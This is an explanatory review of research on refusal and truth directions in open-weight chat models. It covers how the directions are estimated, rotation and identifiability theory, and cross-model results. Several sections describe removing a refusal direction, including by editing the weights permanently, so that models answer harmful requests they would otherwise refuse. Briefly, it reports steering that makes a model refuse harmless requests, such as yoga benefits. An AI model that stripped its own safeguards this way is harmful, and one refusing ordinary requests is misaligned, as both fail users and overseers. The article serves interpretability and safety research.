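# Refusal and truth directions found again across open-weight language models

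## What refusal and truth directions are and how they are estimated

Refusal and truth directions are vectors that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity. When they remove a refusal direction from that activity, the model answers many requests it would otherwise decline. When they add it, the model declines harmless requests too. True statements produce activity that lies further along a truth direction than the activity false statements produce. Researchers have reported both kinds of direction in many open-weight models, and several papers call them universal, which can mean that a vector works on new inputs, at another layer of the same model, or in a different model.

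### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The models in this report are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes another vector for every token and adds it to the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers can pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

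An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token for one input. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model that is the main case in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A twenty-token prompt therefore yields 640 activations, and researchers must first choose among them to estimate a single direction.

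For statements, the usual choice is the last token, because an activation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) supported this choice experimentally in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran LLaMA-2-13B, an earlier Meta model, on a prompt that ended with a false statement placing Chicago in Canada. They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto and the statement was true, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying had an effect at three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark took the activations over the last word and full stop to hold the model's representation of whether the whole statement is true.

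A base model has learned only to predict text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them, which produces a chat model. The two are different checkpoints (sets of trained parameters). A chat model receives each request inside a template, with a few marker tokens between the request and the answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) take activations at these markers, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started its reply.

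### Estimating a direction and intervening on it

The search for refusal and truth directions relies only on a weak form of the "linear representation hypothesis", which holds that some features are approximately directions in a model's activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a strong form, which holds that all or nearly all features are.

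The simplest estimate is the difference-in-means:

d = m₁ − m₀,  r = d / |d|

Here m₁ is the mean activation over inputs that have the property (harmful requests, or true statements), m₀ is the mean over inputs that lack it, and |d| is the length of d, so r has length one. Arditi and colleagues compute d from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and marker token, which gives a large set of candidates. They choose the refusal direction by its effect on behaviour, testing each candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind and keeping the one that best suppresses refusal when removed and best induces it when added, while changing little else. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use much the same method and discard candidates that shift the probabilities of the first answer token on other inputs by more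 than a fixed limit.

Work on truth relies more on the linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each coordinate of the activation:

p(true) = σ(wᵀ(x − m)),  σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In this formula, x is the activation, m is the mean over all training examples, and σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p fits the labels, and Poulis and colleagues define the resulting w as the truth direction at that layer. They judge it by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference-in-means r can also serve as a probe, by replacing w when computing the score.

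Two operations turn a direction into an experiment on behaviour. Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, and steering adds a multiple of r:

x′ = x − r rᵀx (ablation)

x′ = x + a r (steering)

The number rᵀx measures how much of r the activation contains, and a sets the strength of the addition. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and token, which keeps the component out of the residual stream, but they add the vector at only one layer. They also show that the removal can be built permanently into the parameters. Replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r rᵀW, and treating the output biases in the same way, has exactly the same effect as ablating at run time.

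Comparing the strength of a push between models requires care, because activations differ enormously in scale. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the variance of activations within each class of texts. It averaged about 0.01 per coordinate in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Google Gemma model. They express the push as a fraction of the activation's length.

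### A worked example

Suppose each activation had two coordinates instead of 4,096, and a researcher recorded four activations, two from harmful requests and two from harmless ones. The values in this example are invented.

| Request | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0.8) | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | (0, 6) | 4.8 | 6 |
| harmful | (10, 6) | 10.8 | 6 |
| harmless | (−3, 2) | −0.2 | 2 |
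| harmless | (7, 2) | 5.8 | 2 |

The harmful mean is (5, 6) and the harmless mean is (2, 2). Their difference is d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation x = (5, 5) has score rᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The point halfway between the two means scores 5.3, so the new request falls on the harmful side. Ablation subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0. Steering with a = 5 moves the harmless mean (2, 2) to the harmful mean (5, 6).

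The direction r does not separate harmful from harmless requests very well in these data. One harmless request scores 5.8 and one harmful request only 4.8, so r orders three of the four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. The error arises because the difference-in-means ignores the wide horizontal spread within each class. Training a probe would give the direction (0, 1), which separates the classes perfectly. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

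### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

The table doesn't show which of the two vectors would change the model's behaviour more. Adding 4 × (0, 1) to the harmless mean gives (2, 6), which the trained probe scores exactly like a harmful request. But real harmful requests average (5, 6), and if later layers also respond to the horizontal coordinate, the model may go on answering as before. A successful probe shows that the information is present at a layer, but testing whether later computation uses it along that direction requires an intervention.

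Marks and Tegmark found this gap in LLaMA-2-13B. They computed one direction with a logistic probe and another with difference-in-means, both from statements about cities, and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two probes classified these statements about equally well. But when added to the activations of false statements, the logistic direction moved the model's output 13% of the way from its usual answer for false statements to its usual answer for true ones, while the difference-in-means direction moved it 77% of the way. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions had nearly the same effect, at 55% and 58%.

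Steering can also succeed with a direction that is poor at separating true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference-in-means from nonfactual text that differed only in whether its last token was likely or unlikely. A probe built this way did worse than chance at telling true from false on some sets of statements, but steering with its direction still moved the smaller model's verdict on false statements 70% of the way to "true". They suspect the test favoured this direction because the test statements were about Spanish vocabulary, where true statements are also more probable.

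Sadeghi and Becker compared directions more systematically in three chat models from different developers. They built a series of directions ranging from a probe adjusted for the spread within each class, like (0, 1) in the example, to the plain difference-in-means, and compared them when each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The directions that best detected truthfulness and sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference-in-means. The gap in steering depended on the concept. The direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference-in-means, while the one that best detected sentiment steered about as well as the difference-in-means.

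In some cases, a readable direction does not give reliable control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports such a direction in a Gemma model making choices in risky wagers. The direction shows whether an earlier gain or loss is final or exists only on paper, even on prompts outside the training set, but steering along it does not reliably change the wagers.

Ablation and steering can disagree too. Steering tests whether adding a vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour in a given setting, while ablation tests whether the vector is necessary for it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that switches a model's output into another language when added. Removing the direction does not fully suppress that language, apparently because the model encodes it in more than one place. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests for refusal, which makes their causal evidence stronger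 than steering alone would, whereas many claims about truth directions rest on classification.

### Three questions inside the word "universal"

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process program code, observes that the literature mostly treats universality as a single yes-or-no question. For directions, that question combines at least three separate questions.

One question is whether a direction works on new data in the model it came from. Wang and colleagues make a claim of this kind in their paper's title, that within each model a vector computed from requests in one language also controls refusal in others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise mean a single boundary inside a model that separates correct from incorrect answers across many tasks. Neither claim implies that a vector from one model would have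 any effect in another.

A direction found at one layer may also hold or fail at another layer of the same model. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer and conclude that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, so a result from one layer does not necessarily apply to the whole model.

Across models, "universal" can mean either that the same procedure finds a similar structure in each model or that a vector copied from one model works in another without a new estimate. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses the word in the first sense. It reports a similar truth structure in models from several families, found by applying the same procedure to each with labelled examples and fresh activations. Arditi and colleagues also computed a separate vector for each of the 13 chat models they studied, so their results are evidence about the procedure but don't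 test whether vectors transfer between models.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a related distinction between functional correspondence, where parts of two models do the same job, and configurational correspondence, where they occupy the same region of the models' internal space. He studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and looked for ones that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used small Pythia models, each trained nine times from different random starting parameters. These heads appeared at about the same point in every training run, after roughly a thousand steps, but their position in the network varied a good deal more.

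Papers define "weak" universality differently, so readers can't tell from the label alone which claim a paper is making. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls universality strong if the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models, and weak if only the underlying principles do, with each model implementing them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Its experiments, on small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups, favour the weak version. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "weak" for the more demanding claim that models with comparable tasks, data and architecture arrive at similar features.

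Repeated success with the same procedure is also easier to get than it may sound, because searching every layer and several token positions gives many chances to find a vector that passes the test. Success across models supports the claim that each contains some direction with the required effect. It is weaker evidence that the direction arises in the same way or has the same function in every model.

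All of these experiments need access to activations, and ablation and steering also need the ability to overwrite them while the model runs. Companies that offer models only online generally return text, so outside researchers use open-weight models, where they can do both with modest computing resources. Bürger and colleagues extracted activations for about 45,000 statements from an eight-billion-parameter model in under two hours on one graphics processor. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses a downloadable Llama model as a stand-in for Anthropic's proprietary ones, assuming that the findings are at least indicative. The same assumption suggests that the procedure for finding refusal and truth directions would work in a closed model, but someone with access would still have to run it there to obtain the vector.

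## Theory: why a vector from one model need not mean anything in another

Two language models can give identical answers to every prompt and still have different activations. A direction is a list of coordinates, and a transformer's design doesn't determine which coordinates represent refusal or truth. Engineers who compress models use this freedom when they rotate a trained model's residual stream and adjust the parameters to keep the outputs the same. A refusal direction computed before the rotation may have no effect in the rotated model.

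### The rotation argument

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this as a theorem. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that RᵀR = I. Multiplying a vector by R rotates or reflects it without changing its length. The modified model has these parameters:

e → R e (the starting vector of each token)

W_in → W_in Rᵀ (every matrix that reads from the residual stream)

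W_out → R W_out and b_out → R b_out (every matrix and bias that writes to it)

W_head → W_head Rᵀ (the last matrix, which turns the final activation into token scores)

We can check the result by following a token through the network, starting from Re instead of e. Before a layer reads an activation x, the model normalises it, which in the simplest case means dividing x by its length. Since R preserves length, normalising Rx gives Rn, where n is the normalised x. The layer then computes W_in RᵀRn = W_in n, as in the original model, so its nonlinear step gives the same output z. The layer adds R W_out z to the stream, and the sum is Rx + R W_out z = R(x + W_out z). So the activation after every layer is R times the original one, and the last matrix cancels R. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation does not affect the nonlinear step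 because R cancels before it and is applied again after it.

If a rotation R turns each of a model's activations x into Rx, the class means become Rm₁ and Rm₀, so the difference-in-means direction r becomes Rr. Its scores do not change, because (Rr)ᵀ(Rx) = rᵀx. Repeating the estimate in the rotated model therefore gives a direction with the same AUROC and the same effect on refusals. A researcher who instead copies r unchanged into the rotated model will measure rᵀRx, which is the score along Rᵀr in the original model, and that direction may have nothing to do with refusal.

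In two dimensions, let R be a quarter-turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), and suppose that harmful requests have the mean activation (3, 1) and harmless ones (−1, 1). The difference is (4, 0), which normalizes to the refusal direction r = (1, 0). After the rotation, the means are (−1, 3) and (−1, −1), their difference is (0, 4), and the refusal direction is (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0, although the two models behave identically. Both rotated means have a projection of −1 onto the old direction (1, 0), so it no longer separates the classes. Ablating it removes the first coordinate, which is the same for both means, and leaves the difference of 4 in the second.

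A low cosine between the refusal directions of two separately trained models is therefore no evidence that they handle refusal differently. Angles within one model are more informative. If r and s are two directions in the same model and R is any rotation of its activation space, then (Rr)ᵀ(Rs) = rᵀs, so the angle between them stays the same.

### Conditions and limits of the argument

The argument needs a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, and most models depart from this slightly. Many use RMSNorm, which divides by the length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *QuaRot* (2024), which applies rotations so that models can run at 4-bit precision, first absorbs these gains into the neighbouring matrices. Replacing W_in with W_in diag(α), where α lists the gains, and setting the gains to 1 gives the same computation and leaves the residual stream unchanged.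 LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so the rotation also works for LayerNorm models.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, took a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 numbers per activation, and multiplied all its matrices by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's loss on test text rose very slightly from about 3.02, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting parameters.

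But their paper also shows that the coordinate axes of a trained model are not arbitrary. If all rotations were equally likely, a feature would spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer of their model. The outliers disappeared when they rotated the activations at random, so the pattern depends on the axes.

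They trained a model whose normalisation treats all directions alike, and it still had outliers, which ruled out normalisation as the cause. Other experiments made rounding error an unlikely explanation. They mainly suspect Adam, a common optimiser, but do not consider the question settled. Adam rescales the update of each parameter separately, so it depends on the axes in which the parameters are stored. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then undoes the rotation. Plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

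The coordinates of a trained model are therefore not wholly arbitrary. This does little to make a vector copied from another model meaningful, though, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate and so doesn't favour coordinate 7 over coordinate 2,000 for a given feature. Two training runs could both tend to align features with the coordinate axes and still place the same feature on different axes.

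### The cosine expected by chance

The cosine of two unrelated directions should be about as near to zero as that of two random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we choose axes so that the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

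By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 is far larger than expected by chance, even though the vectors are nearly perpendicular. But real directions aren't random. Two directions from the same model can both have large components on the outlier coordinates, which would raise their cosine even if the concepts were unrelated.

A vector from one model cannot be used directly in a model of a different width. A vector of 4,096 numbers has no cosine with an activation of 1,280 numbers and cannot be added to it, even if the two models compute the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to widen a model without changing its outputs by replacing R with a rectangular matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. A direction from the original model must be mapped by that matrix before it can be used in the wider one. Sadeghi and Becker say they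 fit a map between models before transferring any direction because the models' dimensions and coordinates differ.

### Layers and related checkpoints

Unlike separate models, the layers of one model share coordinates, because they all add to one residual stream. If one layer wrote in rotated coordinates and the others did not, the layers that read the sum could not use it correctly. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, states that the same rotation R must apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. A vector from layer 10 therefore refers to the same coordinates at layer 20. The model may still represent the concept differently there, since any layer in between can write it along a new direction or remove it from the old one.

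A checkpoint trained from another should also share its coordinates. A chat model starts with its base model's parameters. Further training could rotate the residual stream only by changing every matrix in a coordinated way, which would bring no benefit because the rotation leaves the outputs unchanged. A chat model therefore probably keeps most of its base model's coordinate system, and two chat models from the same base probably share one. No theorem guarantees this, and training can also move a concept within fixed coordinates, so experiments that reuse a vector in another checkpoint have to measure how well it transfers. This argument does not apply to models trained from different random starting parameters, even if their architecture, width and training data are the same.

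### What identical outputs imply about representations

The rotation argument shows that a model's outputs leave its activations partly undetermined. Identifiability theorems put a limit on how much they leave open. The best-known result for this kind of model comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It concerns the final activation f(x) of a text x and the vector g(y) that the last matrix assigns to each token y:

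p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

Suppose two models of equal width d assign the same next-token probabilities after every text. Suppose also that at least one of them satisfies a "diversity" condition, meaning that its final activations span all d dimensions, and so do the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between each token's vector and that of a fixed token y₀. Then there is an invertible matrix M such that f′(x) = M f(x) for every text x, where f(x) and f′(x) are the final activations of the first and second models.

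The proof starts by taking logarithms, which gives log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)). The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Choosing d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent gives d linear equations, and solving them expresses one model's activation as a linear function of the other's. This requires more tokens than dimensions, and language models usually have far more. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its activations have at most a few thousand dimensions.

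If the theorem applies, a concept that one model encodes linearly in its final activations is also linear in the other's. The vectors for the concept differ between the models, and if M stretches space as well as rotating it, steering vectors and probes change differently. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate. A steering vector (1, 1) in the first model becomes (2, 1) in the second, but a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because its first weight must be halved to give the same scores. The cosine of these two new vectors is 0.8. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use one formula for probes and another for steering when they carry directions through a fitted map.

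*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and drops the diversity condition. In this version, the linear relation holds only for the part of the activations that affects token probabilities, and the rest can differ arbitrarily between models. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models with a given output distribution or in none. One of these is a form of linear probing. Suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" is added to a text, and a linear formula can predict how the model will divide its probability between "yes" and "no" from its final activation for the text without the question. Every model with the same outputs then has such a formula. The same reasoning would apply to a question about whether a statement is true, but the property concerns the model's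 answer, which may be wrong.

These theorems apply only to the final activations, whereas researchers often compute refusal and truth directions in earlier layers. Sadeghi and Becker worked at about 44% of each model's depth. The theorems also assume identical outputs, which no two real models have. The difference is most obvious between a base model and a chat model that refuses requests the base model would continue. Marconato and colleagues note that their proof also assumes a common vocabulary, and that training leads to identical outputs only if the models have enough capacity to match the data exactly. They also observe that parallel vectors appear in language models more consistently than the theorem requires, and suggest that architecture or training may push models towards similar solutions.

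### Models whose outputs are only close

Two models can have nearly identical outputs while their final activations are far from any linear relation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that such pairs exist with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence below any positive threshold. KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness, averages the log-ratio of two models' probabilities and is closely related to the training loss.

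Their construction starts from a model whose token vectors all have the same length, and in which each text's activation is closest in direction to the vector of its most likely token. To make the second model, they shuffle the vectors among the tokens and move each activation so that it keeps the same angle to the vector of its most likely token. As the token vectors grow longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same token for each text, and the divergence goes to zero. The activations remain rearranged, however, and for some shuffles no linear map can undo the rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues observed a similar mechanism in trained image classifiers, some of which performed similarly well but had dissimilar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

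A stricter measure does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Unlike the KL divergence, the difference in logits stays large when two models disagree about very unlikely tokens. If the logits are close on average, then the final activations are close to linearly related, and a concept that one model encodes linearly has a nearly matching probe in the other. The KL divergence bounds this distance only if every token's probability is at least some number τ:

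(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million and the bound is useless in practice.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues distilled a classifier of bird images whose activations also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained on KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear probes recovered the attributes only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. For students trained on a version of the logit distance, probe accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KL training, since the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Although the experiments used images and small activation spaces,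 they give reason not to assume that a language model distilled from another inherits its truth direction.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

The theorems allow good models to differ, but trained models may still become more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the reality behind their data. According to Trott's summary, the hypothesis predicts more convergence between larger models trained on more data.

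Some results fit the prediction. Roeder, Metz and Kingma found that representations came closer to being linearly related as they increased model capacity and the amount of data. In synthetic experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike. Trott's study of attention heads in small Pythia models offers weaker support. The development of previous-token heads during training was more closely correlated between larger models than between smaller ones, but models can develop these heads at similar times without arranging their activations similarly.

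The main theoretical objection among these results comes from the counterexamples of Nielsen and colleagues, which show that good prediction alone doesn't guarantee convergence. The hypothesis therefore needs an additional cause, such as training favouring some solutions over others. How much convergence a study finds also depends on its measure of similarity. Even a strong form of the hypothesis would not justify copying a vector between models. A rotated copy of a model preserves every distance and angle between activations, so the two models would be identical on a measure based on these, although the same vector can have different meanings in them. Convergence would improve the chances of finding similar concepts in a new model and of connecting the two models with a simple map.

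### Trott's five axes, applied to directions

Functional and configurational correspondence are two of five axes along which Trott thinks a claim about a mechanism might hold across models. Applied to a refusal or truth direction, the axes give five different claims:

| Axis | What the models have in common | Claim about a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job | In each model, removing some direction reduces refusals, or some direction separates true from false statements |
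| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training | The direction first works after a similar number of training tokens |
| Positional | It has a similar place in the network | The direction works best at the same layer, or the same fraction of the depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in a similar way | Corresponding components write to the direction and read from it |
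| Configurational | It occupies the same region of weight or activation space | The vectors themselves point the same way |

Trott considers only the functional claim strictly necessary for saying that two models have the same mechanism. It is also the easiest to test, since it allows a new vector in each model. Evidence on the other axes would strengthen the case that the models do something similar internally.

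The rotation argument applies most directly to the configurational axis. Comparing raw vectors makes sense for checkpoints with a common origin, but it is uninformative for separately trained models, which can only be compared through a map between their activation spaces. Relational claims are more robust because they concern connections inside each model. If a layer writes to a direction in one model, the corresponding layer of a rotated copy writes to the rotated direction.

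Claims about which layer a mechanism appears in can fail even between closely related models. In the smallest Pythia model, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some training runs and in layer 4 in others, although only the random starting parameters differed. Testing claims about how a mechanism develops requires checkpoints saved during training, which most developers do not release. A further question for refusal is whether the direction already exists in the base model or only appears during chat training.

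Trott also considers the objection that researchers have little need to know what generalises if automated methods can quickly find the relevant mechanism in each new model. He replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike, and in which respects, to make sense of the results. The objection has some force for directions, since a difference-in-means estimate needs only a few hundred labelled examples. Repeating that estimate in a new model tests the functional claim directly, without assuming that the models share coordinates.

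## Refusal directions estimated separately in many chat models

Arditi and colleagues repeated the estimate in 13 chat models and found a working refusal direction in every one. The models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and come from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Developers taught the Gemma and Llama models to refuse by training them on preferences between alternative answers, and the Qwen and Yi models by fine-tuning them on examples. Later studies have mostly found the same effect in newer models but differ on what the direction represents.

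### The test in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues drew harmful requests from three public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To compare the candidate vectors quickly, they listed the tokens that usually begin a refusal in each model family, such as the start of "I cannot", and added up their probabilities to get p, the chance of a refusal. The score is log(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means a 50% chance of refusal, −4 about 2% and 4 about 98%.

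Besides changing little else, a candidate had to raise the average score on the 32 harmless validation requests above 0 when added. Among those that qualified, they chose the one whose ablation gave the lowest average score on the harmful ones. They left out the last layers, where a vector might work only by blocking the opening words of a refusal. The chosen vectors had these scores:

| Model | Harmful requests, after ablation | Harmless requests, after addition |
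|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | −7.8 | 0.1 |

Ablation worked well in every model, and even the weakest score, −4.2 in Qwen 72B, corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. The results of addition varied much more. In Llama-3 70B the chosen vector barely qualified, with a score equivalent to a 53% chance of refusal, and addition also had less effect on the Qwen and Yi models than on Gemma or the smaller Llama-3. The families have different lists of opening tokens, so small differences between their scores mean little.

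These scores show only that some candidate works in each model, and the best of many candidates (160 in Llama-3 8B) can look good on 32 requests partly by luck. The held-out tests address this by using 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, and 100 unused instructions from Alpaca. Ablation still reduced refusals of the harmful requests and addition still caused refusals of the harmless ones, so the vectors were not merely fitted to the requests used to select them. The tests don't rule out that other vectors would also work.

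In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. The share of answers that a separate classifier labeled safe fell less, from 97% to 15%, because some answers are harmless without being refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama-3 70B responded that there is none.

Other checks make it unlikely that ablation simply damages the model or stops it from producing certain phrases. The ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly changed no more than expected from noise, and fell clearly only in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes,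 which are close to topics that chat models refuse.

The Llama-2 results also show that models can still answer safely after ablation. Ablated Llama-2 models of all three sizes complied with harmful requests less than a third as often when a conversation began with Meta's standard safety instructions as when it didn't. The same instructions made little difference to the ablated Qwen models. People who download a model can still greatly weaken its refusals, so refusal training alone is not a dependable safeguard for open-weight models.

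### Newer models and random controls

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, estimated the refusal direction again in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests. Before using it in other experiments, they confirmed that adding it could make the models refuse harmless requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar check for directions estimated in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Removing the directions lowered the refusal rate, and adding them raised it.

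A large enough disturbance of any kind might also stop a model from refusing, so several studies repeat the intervention with random vectors. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rate unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 22% to 45% in Qwen3 1.7B. Part of the effect of ablation in small models may therefore be general disruption, which makes this control more important for them than for large models.

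*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random vectors as a control for steering. It studies a broader behaviour than refusal, in which models decline to answer because a question is ambiguous, beyond their knowledge or unsafe. Adding random vectors of increasing size produced no clear trend in how often the models declined, but this control was run only once.

A random vector is a fairly easy control to beat, because most directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have little to do with how activations vary. A harder control is a direction estimated from the same activations with shuffled labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that neither three random directions nor one from a probe with shuffled labels changed a small model's behaviour at a moderate strength. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applies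 both controls to models that decline questions an image can't answer. Its claim that the estimated direction is special covers only two of the seven prompting conditions and only the particular control vectors drawn.

The evidence for one dominant direction also differs between families. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) looks for the main direction in which alignment training changed activations on safety-related prompts, after subtracting the change it also caused on other prompts. The average cosine between this direction and the usual refusal direction was 0.86 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the original study, Qwen models were also among those that responded least to adding the refusal direction. But those models were from a different generation, and the two studies measured different things, so this is at most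 a hint of a family difference.

Even within one model, different methods can give quite different refusal directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a vector optimised to make refusal openings more likely. This vector had a cosine of 0.25 with the difference-in-means direction and mainly promoted the word "As", as in "As an AI". Either could reasonably be called the refusal direction, but the optimised vector may represent little more than a choice of opening word.

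### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests in the training data and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both content and response, and a difference-in-means can't separate the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and some of their examples suggest this. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

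Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared each request's activation with the mean for refused harmful requests and the mean for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mostly by harmfulness, so refused harmless requests were still closer to the harmless mean. At the last marker token before the reply, activations grouped mostly by whether the model refused.

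Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Still, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals.

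Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal predict opposite answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

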